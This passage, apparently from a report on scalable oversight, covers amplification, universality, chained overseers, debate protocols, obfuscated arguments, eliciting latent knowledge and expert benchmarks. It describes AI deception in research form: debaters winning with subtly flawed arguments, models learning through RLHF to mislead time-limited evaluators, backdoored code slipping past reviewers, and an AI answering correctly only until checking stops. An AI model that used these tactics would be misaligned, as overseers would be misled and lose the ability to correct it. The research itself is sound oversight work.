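What extra computing power adds depends partly on how the copies communicate. Zhu distinguishes a weak HCH, whose copies only ask and answer questions, from a strong HCH, whose copies can also talk to each other directly and write to a shared memory. Zhu thinks a weak HCH of someone who doesn't know calculus would struggle to work out how to build a rocket. A strong HCH might manage it, because knowledge could build up in the shared memory while each person worked without understanding the whole. But that lack of understanding brings back Yudkowsky's worry about safety. Zhu lists as an open problem whether people can split up every task that matters without in effect becoming the transistors of a machine they don't understand.

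Yudkowsky's second objection would apply even if splitting worked perfectly. A neural network that plays Go might choose better moves if it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to reproduce what the first produces after 100 steps, run that for another 200 steps, and so on. If the original network would have stopped improving at some point, the copies would stop there too, because nothing in the procedure checks who wins the game. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually. If he is right, extra computing power brings forward conclusions the person would have reached anyway. It can't correct a mistake the person would never notice.

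On distillation, Yudkowsky argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, beating a historical Go master in a match is easier than playing so much like the master that scholars can't tell the difference. A model capable of near-perfect imitation would therefore already be dangerously capable, while a cruder one might lose the good intentions of the person it imitates. Christiano plans for a smarter, amplified overseer to inspect the reasoning of the weaker model it is training, rather than relying on perfect imitation. He says he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if someone showed that such inspection was impossible.

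### An overseer who knows everything the AI knows

Inspection of this kind works only if the overseer can find out whatever the model has found out. Google DeepMind's definition of amplified oversight assumes such an overseer. Christiano tried to define this requirement precisely in *Towards formalizing universality*.

He begins with what it means for a computation to believe something. A chess program may have no sentence in its memory about who is winning, but someone who watches its moves and assumes it wants to win can infer that it expects Black to win from a certain position. There are many reasonable ways to ascribe beliefs, and the overseer has to do at least as well as the computation under every one of them.

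Let A be the overseer, C the computation, and X any quantity on which both have an estimate. A is better informed than C if an outside observer who learns both estimates will always go with A's. If C puts the chance that a bridge will collapse at 30% and A puts it at 2%, the observer should also say 2%, without moving towards C's figure at all. Christiano writes this as

𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ]

where 𝔼 is the observer's expectation, 𝔼ᴬ is A's estimate, and Φ is anything the observer might learn about the two sets of estimates. An overseer is universal if this holds for every computation C. No fixed overseer could achieve that, because some computations will always be more sophisticated, so A gets more resources as C becomes more complex. Christiano hopes that A would need to be only slightly more powerful than C.

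This standard is based on the observer's trust, which could be misplaced. Christiano accepts this because he aims to remove the reasons people now have for expecting something bad to happen. Whether an overseer meets the standard also depends on who the observer is. Google's engineers might consider an overseer universal while the users of their product do not, because the users know things that the overseer doesn't.

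HCH, a tree of people, might meet the standard by checking the rules a program reasons from and then using them itself. Suppose a developer searches through simple programs for one that predicts past data well, and finds one that reasons from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow the program's reasoning and check how well its rules explain the past data. If they explain it well, they are probably true, and HCH can draw the same conclusions from them as the program does.

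Other programs are harder to follow, such as one that simulates a room atom by atom, with two people in it. The simulation contains a lot of information about what those people will do, but HCH would first have to work out which atoms make up a person and how those atoms' movements relate to anything a human cares about. Christiano doubts that any of the practical versions he lists would be universal without further ideas. He also thinks designers would have to limit what each person in the tree sees, since people may behave badly when given arbitrarily complex inputs, but every such limit cuts the person off from some of their own knowledge.

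Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* is about whether the standard can be met at all for talent like that of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes of insight he could not explain. In one anecdote, he was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task was to find the house for which the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, which anyone can check in a minute, since both sides add up to 20,706. Ramanujan replied with a formula that covered every street with such a house. When asked how he had found it, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to his mind.

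Zhu has no doubt that a tree of people could check results like these, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of Ramanujan's. But a universal overseer of an AI that reasoned like Ramanujan would have to know what the AI knew, including things the AI had not yet proved. Zhu sees no reason to think people could reproduce such intuitions by splitting questions into parts. Hubinger similarly argues that if hard problems need flashes of insight that trees of people can't produce, a model trained to imitate those trees won't be able to compete with other AIs.

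Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's work, replied that HCH would presumably have to reverse engineer the AI, understand why its methods work and then reason in the same way. He found this plausible but saw no reason why it should be quick. Understanding an opaque program might require new mathematical theory, and the effort required could grow much faster than the program. That would undermine Christiano's hope for an overseer only slightly more powerful than the AI. Another commenter suggested limiting this effort by having the overseer reject anything it can't understand within a fixed multiple of the AI's own effort. That would be safer, but the overseer might have to reject some of the AI's best ideas.

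The overseer could also reasonably trust the AI's intuition. If 3,900 of an AI's claims have been checked and nearly all were right, the overseer has good evidence for the next one, even without knowing where it came from. This works for an honest Ramanujan but fails for an AI that gives correct answers only until the overseer stops checking, because both have the same record up to that point. The overseer may therefore not need universality for mathematics that people can check. Universality is most needed for claims that nobody can check, and for AIs that may have a reason to mislead.

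### Chains of overseers

Developers can also use computing power to run several AI overseers, either side by side or in a chain. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) run several weaker overseers side by side and combine their scores into a penalty on risky actions. They found that this penalty could restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned AI on programming tasks.

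A chain works like Christiano's early plan for strengthening Hugh and Arthur together, except that the first overseer is a trusted weak model instead of a person. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop a misbehaving opponent, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player 400 points ahead is expected to win about 91% of games.

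More links make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Take one of their illustrative cases, in which the final AI is 500 points more capable than the first overseer in general. The game favours overseers by 200 points, so the AI's effective lead is 300. Their formula then gives:

| Steps in the chain | Chance that the overseer wins each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
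| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |

Two steps are best here, but the gain over one is small. Longer chains help more when the game strongly favours the overseer. When the game favours the opponent even if both are equally capable, a single step is best, and extra steps only add chances to fail.

Engels and colleagues then applied the formula to four games, using the best chain length for each and a general gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final AI.

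| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much higher than the other three, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50% in Debate, while a random player almost never wins the other games. All four figures are therefore poor, and they fall further as the gap grows.

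The calculation is rough and could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and multiplied the results, without observing a whole chain. Their formula also rests on the generous assumption that a model that has lost one round is a fully trustworthy overseer in the next. But the researchers told the opponents to cheat, whereas a real chain would include training meant to make each model trustworthy before it oversees the next.

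The programming game also shows that a more capable opponent is not always harder to catch. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no better at deceiving the reviewer than those of weaker models. Many of the backdoors were obvious to humans, so a chain made only of AI reviewers could miss flaws that a programmer would have seen. Adding more AI reviewers would not fix this if they all had the same blind spot.

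## How can AI assistants help a person judge work beyond their own skill?

An AI assistant can help a person judge work beyond their own skill by finding a part of it that is small enough for them to check. The person still gives the verdict, unlike in a chain made only of AI reviewers. The difficulty is making sure that checking this part is enough to judge the whole.

### Critics

In a 3,000-page contract, a clause on page 40 might contradict one on page 2,100. At three minutes a page, a lawyer would need 150 hours to read the whole contract, and could still fail to connect the two clauses. If an assistant quotes them side by side, the lawyer can see the problem in minutes. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works.

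An AI critic searches the work for flaws, and the overseer decides whether the flaws it reports are real. Because the overseer can look at the flagged passages themselves, they have to trust the critic only when it reports nothing.

Robert Moses, a powerful New York official, exploited the lack of a good critic. He drafted state bills containing clauses that gave him extra power, and legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that this could not have worked if a second Robert Moses had opposed the first and pointed out the clauses.

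If developers reward an AI critic whenever the overseer accepts a criticism, it learns to report anything the overseer will accept, including harmless clauses that look sinister. The overseer then needs help to judge the criticism, and that help may mislead too. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting two AIs keep answering each other until a person can decide which is right.

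### A debate about the contract

In a debate, two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and may be told to choose whichever AI said the most useful true thing. Training rewards each AI for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose the question is whether a client should sign the contract. One AI, Alice, answers yes, and the other, Bob, answers no.

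1. Bob points to clause 212, which lets the supplier raise its price at any time.
2. Alice replies that clause 1,840 limits increases in the price of goods to 3% a year.
3. Bob replies that the client is buying a service, so the limit doesn't apply.
4. Alice quotes a definition on page 12, which counts services as goods.
5. Bob has no answer and resigns.

The judge needed to read only three short passages. But stopping after Bob's first or second statement would have been a mistake, because the contract looked bad at both points. The debate should therefore end when one AI no longer expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure earlier.

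Bob can't switch to a different objection after losing this one. If the contract had a worse flaw, he should have started with it, and training should teach him to do so, so his defeat is also evidence against the objections he didn't raise. If each of the four statements had five possible versions, the debate could have gone 625 ways, but the judge saw only one. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether an expert's opening move was good, but can count the score after two experts finish the game.

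The judge must see the real clauses, because neither side can prove anything about text the judge can't see. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the judge never sees the coin.

Human judges don't need to attend every debate, because developers can train a model to predict their verdicts, as in RLHF. After training, the AI can answer questions without holding a debate.

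### How much can a limited judge decide?

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out what debate could achieve in principle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the question. For a question of length 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while an exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰, far more than any computer could carry out.

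H can decide harder problems when the AIs may make more statements. In the table, q is the question, ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "for every reply y".

| What the AIs add | When H should answer yes | Problems H can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H(q) | P: problems a polynomial-time algorithm can solve |
| One statement | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: problems whose solutions such an algorithm can check |
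| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A polynomial number of alternating statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to illustrate how debate can handle these problems. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64, but suppose Alice says there are 19. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 19, so at least one is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

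| Range Bob picks | Primes according to Alice | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 (the original claim) | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 |
| 61–64 | 2 | 1 |
| 63–64 | 1 | 0 |
| 63 | 1 | 0 |

After six halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 63 is prime, and the judge can see that 63 = 7 × 9. The judge has done a few additions and checked one number. For all the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, 100 halvings would be enough.

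The same method works for any computation with limited memory. Alice states the result and what the memory contained halfway through. Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. A memory of n bits can hold only 2ⁿ different patterns, and a computation that returns to an earlier pattern will repeat itself forever. Any computation that finishes therefore takes at most about 2ⁿ steps, so about n halvings will find the mistake. If Alice and Bob both play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

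Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy. It assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that Bob always knows which half is wrong, though finding the wrong half could require enormous computing power. Their method for checking simulations also works only if the simulation involves no randomness.

### Cross-examination

A debater can also win by using a word in two senses. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people playing both sides, and they changed the rules because of this and other tricks.

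Suppose the contract lets the client cancel after any "material" change by the supplier, but makes the client pay a penalty for any material change of its own. If Bob objects that the client couldn't cancel over a 10% price rise, Alice can say that 10% is material. If he objects that the client would pay a penalty for cutting its order by 10%, she can say that 10% isn't material. A debate follows only one of these objections, so the judge never sees the contradiction.

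Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate, before she knew which objection he would choose. The copy can't fit its answer to his objection, just as suspects whom police question separately can't fit their stories to each other's. Bob asks the copy whether a 10% change is material. If it says yes, the client would have to pay the penalty, and if it says no, the client couldn't cancel over the price rise.

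In theory, this expands the class of problems the judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems with exponentially long solutions. Alice could never state such a solution in full, but Bob can ask separate copies of her about different parts of it and show the judge any conflict between their answers.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. If this is true, they hope that the best strategy for both AIs will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat whether the assumption holds as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

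Even with a fair and patient judge, the assumption holds only if the honest AI can find the refutation and present it in a form the judge can follow. Training could also cause problems if the AIs learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to the next dishonest strategy that appears.

A weak judge may also teach the AIs bad habits. Irving told 80,000 Hours that an AI trained to beat a Go opponent of fixed strength quickly learns tricks that work only on that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. Irving, once a strong amateur, noticed a similar effect on his own game when he played too many weak opponents. A debater trained long enough on the verdicts of a judge with a fixed weakness may likewise learn to exploit that weakness instead of arguing well.

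### Flaws that nobody can find

The strongest objection to the assumption came from experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI. People debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules to prevent it, until they came to a trick they could not prevent.

A dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake. The honest debater could tell that something was wrong, but not where. The dishonest debater didn't know where the mistake was either, but could claim that an honest opponent would be able to point to any mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

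Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. Bob, who correctly says the argument is flawed, has to choose one step for the judge to check. He can only guess, so if he loses whenever that step is true, he will lose 99 debates out of 100.

The judge also learns very little from Bob's failure. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. Even in the flawed argument, a randomly chosen step would be true 99% of the time, so checking one step and finding it true should lower the judge's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 49.7%. To bring it below 5%, the judge would have to check 95 of the 100 steps and find them all true.

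If the judge ruled against any long argument that neither side could fully verify, the honest side would lose some debates, because some correct conclusions need long arguments. Accepting such arguments would let obfuscated ones win.

Bob can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. For example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime and divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, asserting that each range contains none. Bob knows that at least one of her assertions is false, but he may not know which. In this case he could ask the judge to run the quick test, but many questions have no such test.

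*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the underlying problem as a difference between what AIs and people can judge. An AI may reach an answer through a short computation that only an AI can follow, while the version a person could follow may be too long for the AI to write out. The natural solution is to keep splitting the short version into simpler parts until a person can judge one of them, but this can fail because both AIs in a debate may know the answer to the whole question without knowing the answers to the parts.

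Obfuscated arguments are also why the PSPACE result doesn't settle whether debate works. With unlimited computing power, Bob would always know which half of a range Alice had miscounted. A real AI has limits, so an opponent can choose arguments whose flaws the AI can't find. Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and thought the problem might be an important limitation for iterated amplification as well as debate.

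### Can better rules solve the problem?

Researchers have since proposed several protocols. Each guarantees that the honest side wins, or that a lie fails, only if certain assumptions about the task hold.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits how much computing the honest side needs. In the simplest version, one AI writes out every step of a computation, the other names a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. The paper proves that arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even for an AI that can compute only for a limited time. But this assumes that the honest AI can carry out the whole computation. In the 100-step example, the guarantee applies if Bob has worked through all 100 steps and knows which one is false, but not if he only knows that the conclusion is wrong.

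Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, is a more direct response to obfuscated arguments. Under earlier rules, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a dishonest debater could use little computing power to force an honest one to solve a hopelessly hard problem. Under the new rules, the honest debater doesn't have to find the false step. A prover AI splits its argument into steps, and an estimator AI gives the probability that each step is true. The prover must then pick one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low.

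In the 100-step example, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't find the flaw either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

But suppose all 100 steps are true, and the estimator gives each one 99% only because its estimates are cautious. The argument as a whole still gets 37%, and the honest prover has to show that a step deserves 100% instead of 99%. The protocol therefore requires stability: small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. A conclusion supported by several independent pieces of evidence can meet this requirement, but one that depends on a chain of 100 essential steps can't. Irving adds that the prover must also know how to answer the claims correctly.

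*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) manages with a single AI that has to convince a weaker verifier. The task is a computation that sometimes consults an oracle, which here means any source of answers the computation relies on, such as a person's judgements. The protocols work on either of two assumptions:

- **The computation is robust.** A few wrong answers from the oracle would not change the result. A majority vote with a wide margin is an example.
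- **The oracle has low degree.** Its answers follow a fairly simple formula, so a lie about one answer conflicts with many others. For example, two points determine a straight line, so anyone who knows them can tell if a third point is false.

Some such assumption is necessary. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), earlier work proved that short arguments of this type are impossible when the oracle's answers are completely random, even if the verifier can ask follow-up questions.

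Human judgements aren't random, but they don't follow a simple formula either, so robustness looks like the more realistic assumption. The paper suggests that redundancy, such as relying on several pieces of evidence instead of one, could make many tasks robust, but it leaves open which real tasks qualify. The verifier also needs a description of the computation, even if they are too weak to run it. People most need an assistant when they don't know how to perform the task at all, and the paper leaves that case for future work.

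*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a related protocol that returns the AI to a saved state before every question so, as in cross-examination, it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. The tests used majority votes over partial views of 50 handwritten-digit images chosen because they met the robustness assumption. On the largest problems, the AI's side of the protocol used about 60 times as much computation as working out the answer directly. The verifier could also have estimated these majorities without the AI by looking at about as many partial views as the protocol required. The test therefore shows that the protocol runs, but not that it helps with a task people find hard.

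### When the person makes mistakes

The protocols above treat human judgements as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead study a person who can make mistakes while checking a single AI's claim. In one example, an AI says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as a speaker being free at a certain time, and checks it against the records. If the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, each check has a 1% chance of finding the problem, as in the 100-step argument.

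At that rate, the organiser needs 299 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict. But each check also risks rejecting a good schedule by mistake. Someone who makes one error in 1,000 checks will complete 299 without an error only 74% of the time, and someone who makes one in 100 will do so only 5% of the time. More checking therefore isn't always better, and Zhang and colleagues work out how many checks keep both kinds of error acceptably rare.

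Some tasks allow much more powerful checks. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). In Freivalds' check, a person multiplies both sides of the claim by the same random list of 0s and 1s and compares the results. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time, wherever the error is, so its chance of passing five checks, each with a new random list, is at most 1 in 32. A check that could likewise detect an error in a long legal or scientific argument without locating it would largely solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, but nobody knows how to make one.

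### Irving and Yudkowsky in 2026

Irving helped create both doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate, but he told 80,000 Hours in 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He thinks any method of scalable oversight will probably run into obfuscated arguments once AIs are beyond what people can reliably supervise.

Experiments haven't settled the question. Irving says that current models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of debate, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours. Irving also thinks that most experiments since Barnes's have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. A good result from a short debate between today's models is therefore weak evidence about whether the problem will appear later.

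Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026, and the LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published the exchange in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligent AI is probably beyond current human institutions, or any institutions much like them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

Irving, though, told 80,000 Hours that if developers have to give a superintelligent AI exactly the right goals, "we're not going to make it". He hopes that an approximately good AI could help correct its own training, and that scalable oversight could work alongside research on how training shapes an AI's character. On this view, debate can miss some lies as long as the other methods catch them.

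### Reasons an AI cannot put into words

Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge from patterns in data. Debate suits step-by-step reasoning, because the AIs can argue about a particular step. It is harder to see what they should argue about if an AI has learned from a million past disputes that contracts written in a certain style tend to end up in court. Its prediction may depend on thousands of weak signals, none of which alone would persuade the person judging the debate.

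People have the same difficulty. In the interview, Irving described ducking under a branch on a hike. His reflexes acted first, and his mind later made up a story in which he saw the branch and then decided to duck. He thinks much of human and AI reasoning is like this. A model may guess an answer and write a convincing justification only when someone asks for one.

The justification may still be useful. Zhang and colleagues distinguish whether an explanation is sound from whether it describes how the AI reached its answer. Mathematicians could check Ramanujan's formulas, for example, without knowing how he found them. If the AI predicts that a clause will cause a dispute, the overseer can look up what happened with similar clauses.

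This is enough to judge a claim that people can test, but Google DeepMind's amplified oversight also requires the overseer to understand reasons that the AI can't describe. For example, an AI might recommend a supplier because of a hidden bias, then give three good reasons for the choice. The overseer could confirm all three without discovering the bias.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI may also have information that it could report but doesn't. Researchers call getting it to report that information "eliciting latent knowledge". The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, illustrated the problem in 2021 with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the people watching see nothing wrong, although the AI may know that the diamond is gone.

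Developers could train a second model, a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can mark its answers only in cases where they know the truth. At least two kinds of reporter would score well:

- a translator, which reports what the AI knows
- an imitator, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe and says that

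The translator and the imitator might agree on all 10,000 questions with known answers. They would disagree about the photograph, but developers who don't know about it would mark the translator wrong. The developers could install a second camera and train the reporter on what both cameras show, but an imitator could then learn to predict what a person with two cameras would believe.

Debate helps with part of this problem. If Alice says the diamond is safe, Bob can win by revealing the photograph, provided he knows about it too. But the judge must be able to confirm what Bob says. If the judge can see only the camera image, they have only the AIs' conflicting claims to go on, as in the debate about a coin that nobody shows them.

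### Assistants trained for oversight

Developers can also train models to make checking easier, instead of asking a general chatbot to help. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which this training also made solutions easier for people to check in limited time. They also describe Self-Proving Models, which learn to convince a hand-written verifier that their answers are correct. The verifier has to reject false claims from any model, so a model can't succeed by making a false claim more persuasive.

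Other researchers train assistants to answer questions in ordinary language about a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working. The answers could reveal a bias that the model leaves out of its own explanation. But these assistants also need training examples with known answers, so their developers have the same difficulty telling a translator from an imitator.

How much any of these assistants helps depends a lot on what developers reward. An assistant rewarded when the overseer finds it helpful may learn to be reassuring. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

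A safer reward would depend on whether the overseer reaches the right verdict. Developers need cases with known answers for this, and can create some by planting flaws. For example, they could change a 3% limit in a contract to 30%, and reward the assistant only if the lawyer finds the change with its help. They should also include contracts with no planted flaw and penalise false alarms, or the assistant will learn to raise suspicion about everything. But people can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of, and this training may not make the assistant better at finding other kinds.

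## Does more time to think make a non-expert as good as an expert?

An assistant can point a reviewer to the right clause, but the reviewer still has to judge it, and the obvious way to help is to give them longer. Over minutes or days, that makes a non-expert as good as an expert only if time was what they lacked. If they lacked knowledge, they have to use the time to acquire it, which usually takes months or years. (Reflection over years raises a different problem, because it might change what the person values.)

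A reviewer with a long contract can spend extra time in three ways:

- **Checking:** following each cross-reference and confirming that the sums add up.
- **Reconsidering:** returning to a clause that seemed harmless at first.
- **Learning:** studying contract law until they can recognise problems they would have read past.

### Half an hour with the whole web

The clearest evidence about missing knowledge comes from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a test that Rein, Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. Experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the question's field then tried to answer them, as did highly skilled non-experts from other fields. The non-experts could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. According to the summary in *Sanity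 Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%.

Guessing alone would score 25%, so the gap in knowledge is wider than it looks. Suppose each person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 65% then means knowing about 53% of the answers, and 34% means knowing about 12%. The correction is rough because people can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer.

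Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) reproduces a worked example that shows why searching helps so little. Two chemists are leaving an organic chemistry laboratory, and one complains that their compounds are "on top of each other". The question is what this most likely means. An organic chemist thinks of chromatography, which separates compounds. Compounds of similar polarity travel about the same distance and end up in the same place, so the right answer is that the polarities are similar. Someone from another field can look up every word in the question without coming across chromatography. They may well choose "similar boiling points", another of the options, because distillation separates liquids by boiling point, and half an hour of reading about distillation would only make that answer seem better.

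GPQA shows that half an hour with a search engine leaves able non-experts far behind specialists on questions like these. It doesn't show how much the half hour helped, because no comparable group had only a minute, or a whole week. The non-experts might have caught up with a month of study, or improved very little after the first ten minutes.

The experts also got 35% of the questions wrong. The leaderboard site Steel.dev gives their score as 74% after discounting mistakes the experts identified in retrospect. A more careful attempt might therefore have prevented at least a quarter of their errors. The rest would include errors caused by gaps in their knowledge and faults in the questions.

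Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, argue that researchers should check whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the actual flaw. If the judge rejected it for an unrelated reason, the verdict is right, but it is hard to be confident that the judge will do as well on other problems. The same applies to the non-experts' 34%, much of which may be luck.

### AI models now outscore the experts

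GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out. Developers now mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. The top model in Vals AI's final ranking took about 66 seconds per question, and another model scored 94% while taking under nine seconds per question.

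The experts' 65% isn't directly comparable with these scores. A question entered the Diamond subset only if the expert validators had answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts had. This rule makes the experts' score on the subset high and the non-experts' score low.

A non-expert could now get nearly every Diamond question right by copying a model's answers. This would raise their score far more than another half hour of searching, but they would be no better at telling whether an answer such as "similar boiling points" was wrong.

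### Three minutes to judge a story

The evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by contrast, had the skills they needed but too little time. They had a story in front of them and had to decide which of two answers to a question about it was correct. All 35 were native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,750 words), which takes about 16 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The evaluators had three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of the story, and they also had to read an AI's argument for one of the answers.

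A second group of ten students, all experienced Python programmers, had ten minutes to decide whether an AI's program was correct. They could write tests and run the program. Both groups judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version was which. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of this task and one on general chatbot preferences.

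| Task | Time limit | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 3 minutes | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 3 minutes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rates from before training may be more useful. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would be wrong 50% of the time, and the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time even before anyone had trained the model to please a judge. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues found in the training code cast doubt on how much the error rate later rose, but not on this result. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, which may have pushed the model towards dense programs that are hard to read.

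More time would probably have helped with the stories. The answer key came from three to five people per question who read without a time limit, so careful readers could evidently work out the answers. But no group judged the same AI arguments without a time limit, so we can't tell how many errors extra time would have prevented.

For the programs, how evaluators use their time matters. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, an average of 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. In the pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model during training for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Some of the trained model's faulty programs then passed every test that an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first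 test. Another ten minutes of simple tests would have helped little, because the evaluators needed harder tests or a program clear enough to read.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) warns that time pressure contributes to errors of judgement that training then builds into the AI. If every reviewer has 10 minutes, training rewards work with a flaw that takes 11 minutes to find as if the flaw weren't there. With 20 minutes, reviewers would catch that flaw, but further training could then favour flaws that take 21 minutes to find. Extra time therefore helps most when the AI hasn't been trained against the same time limit, for example in a final check before release.

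### When does a second look help?

People who have the relevant knowledge often do better when they reconsider. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy*, used eraser marks to find changed answers on 1,561 psychology exams. Of these changes, 51% were from wrong to right, 25% were from right to wrong, and the rest were from one wrong answer to another. But these students had taken the course, and they changed only the answers they had come to doubt. A reviewer who has never studied contract law may not know which first impressions to doubt.

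Reconsidering alone also has limits, because people tend to repeat their own mistakes. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and had them guess again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. But an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. A reviewer may therefore gain more by returning to a decision later than by spending another hour on it now, but a colleague's opinion would help more than either.

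Specialists can improve a great deal if they have a reason to look again. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the area, and chose the three of six reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest, and told the specialists that full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

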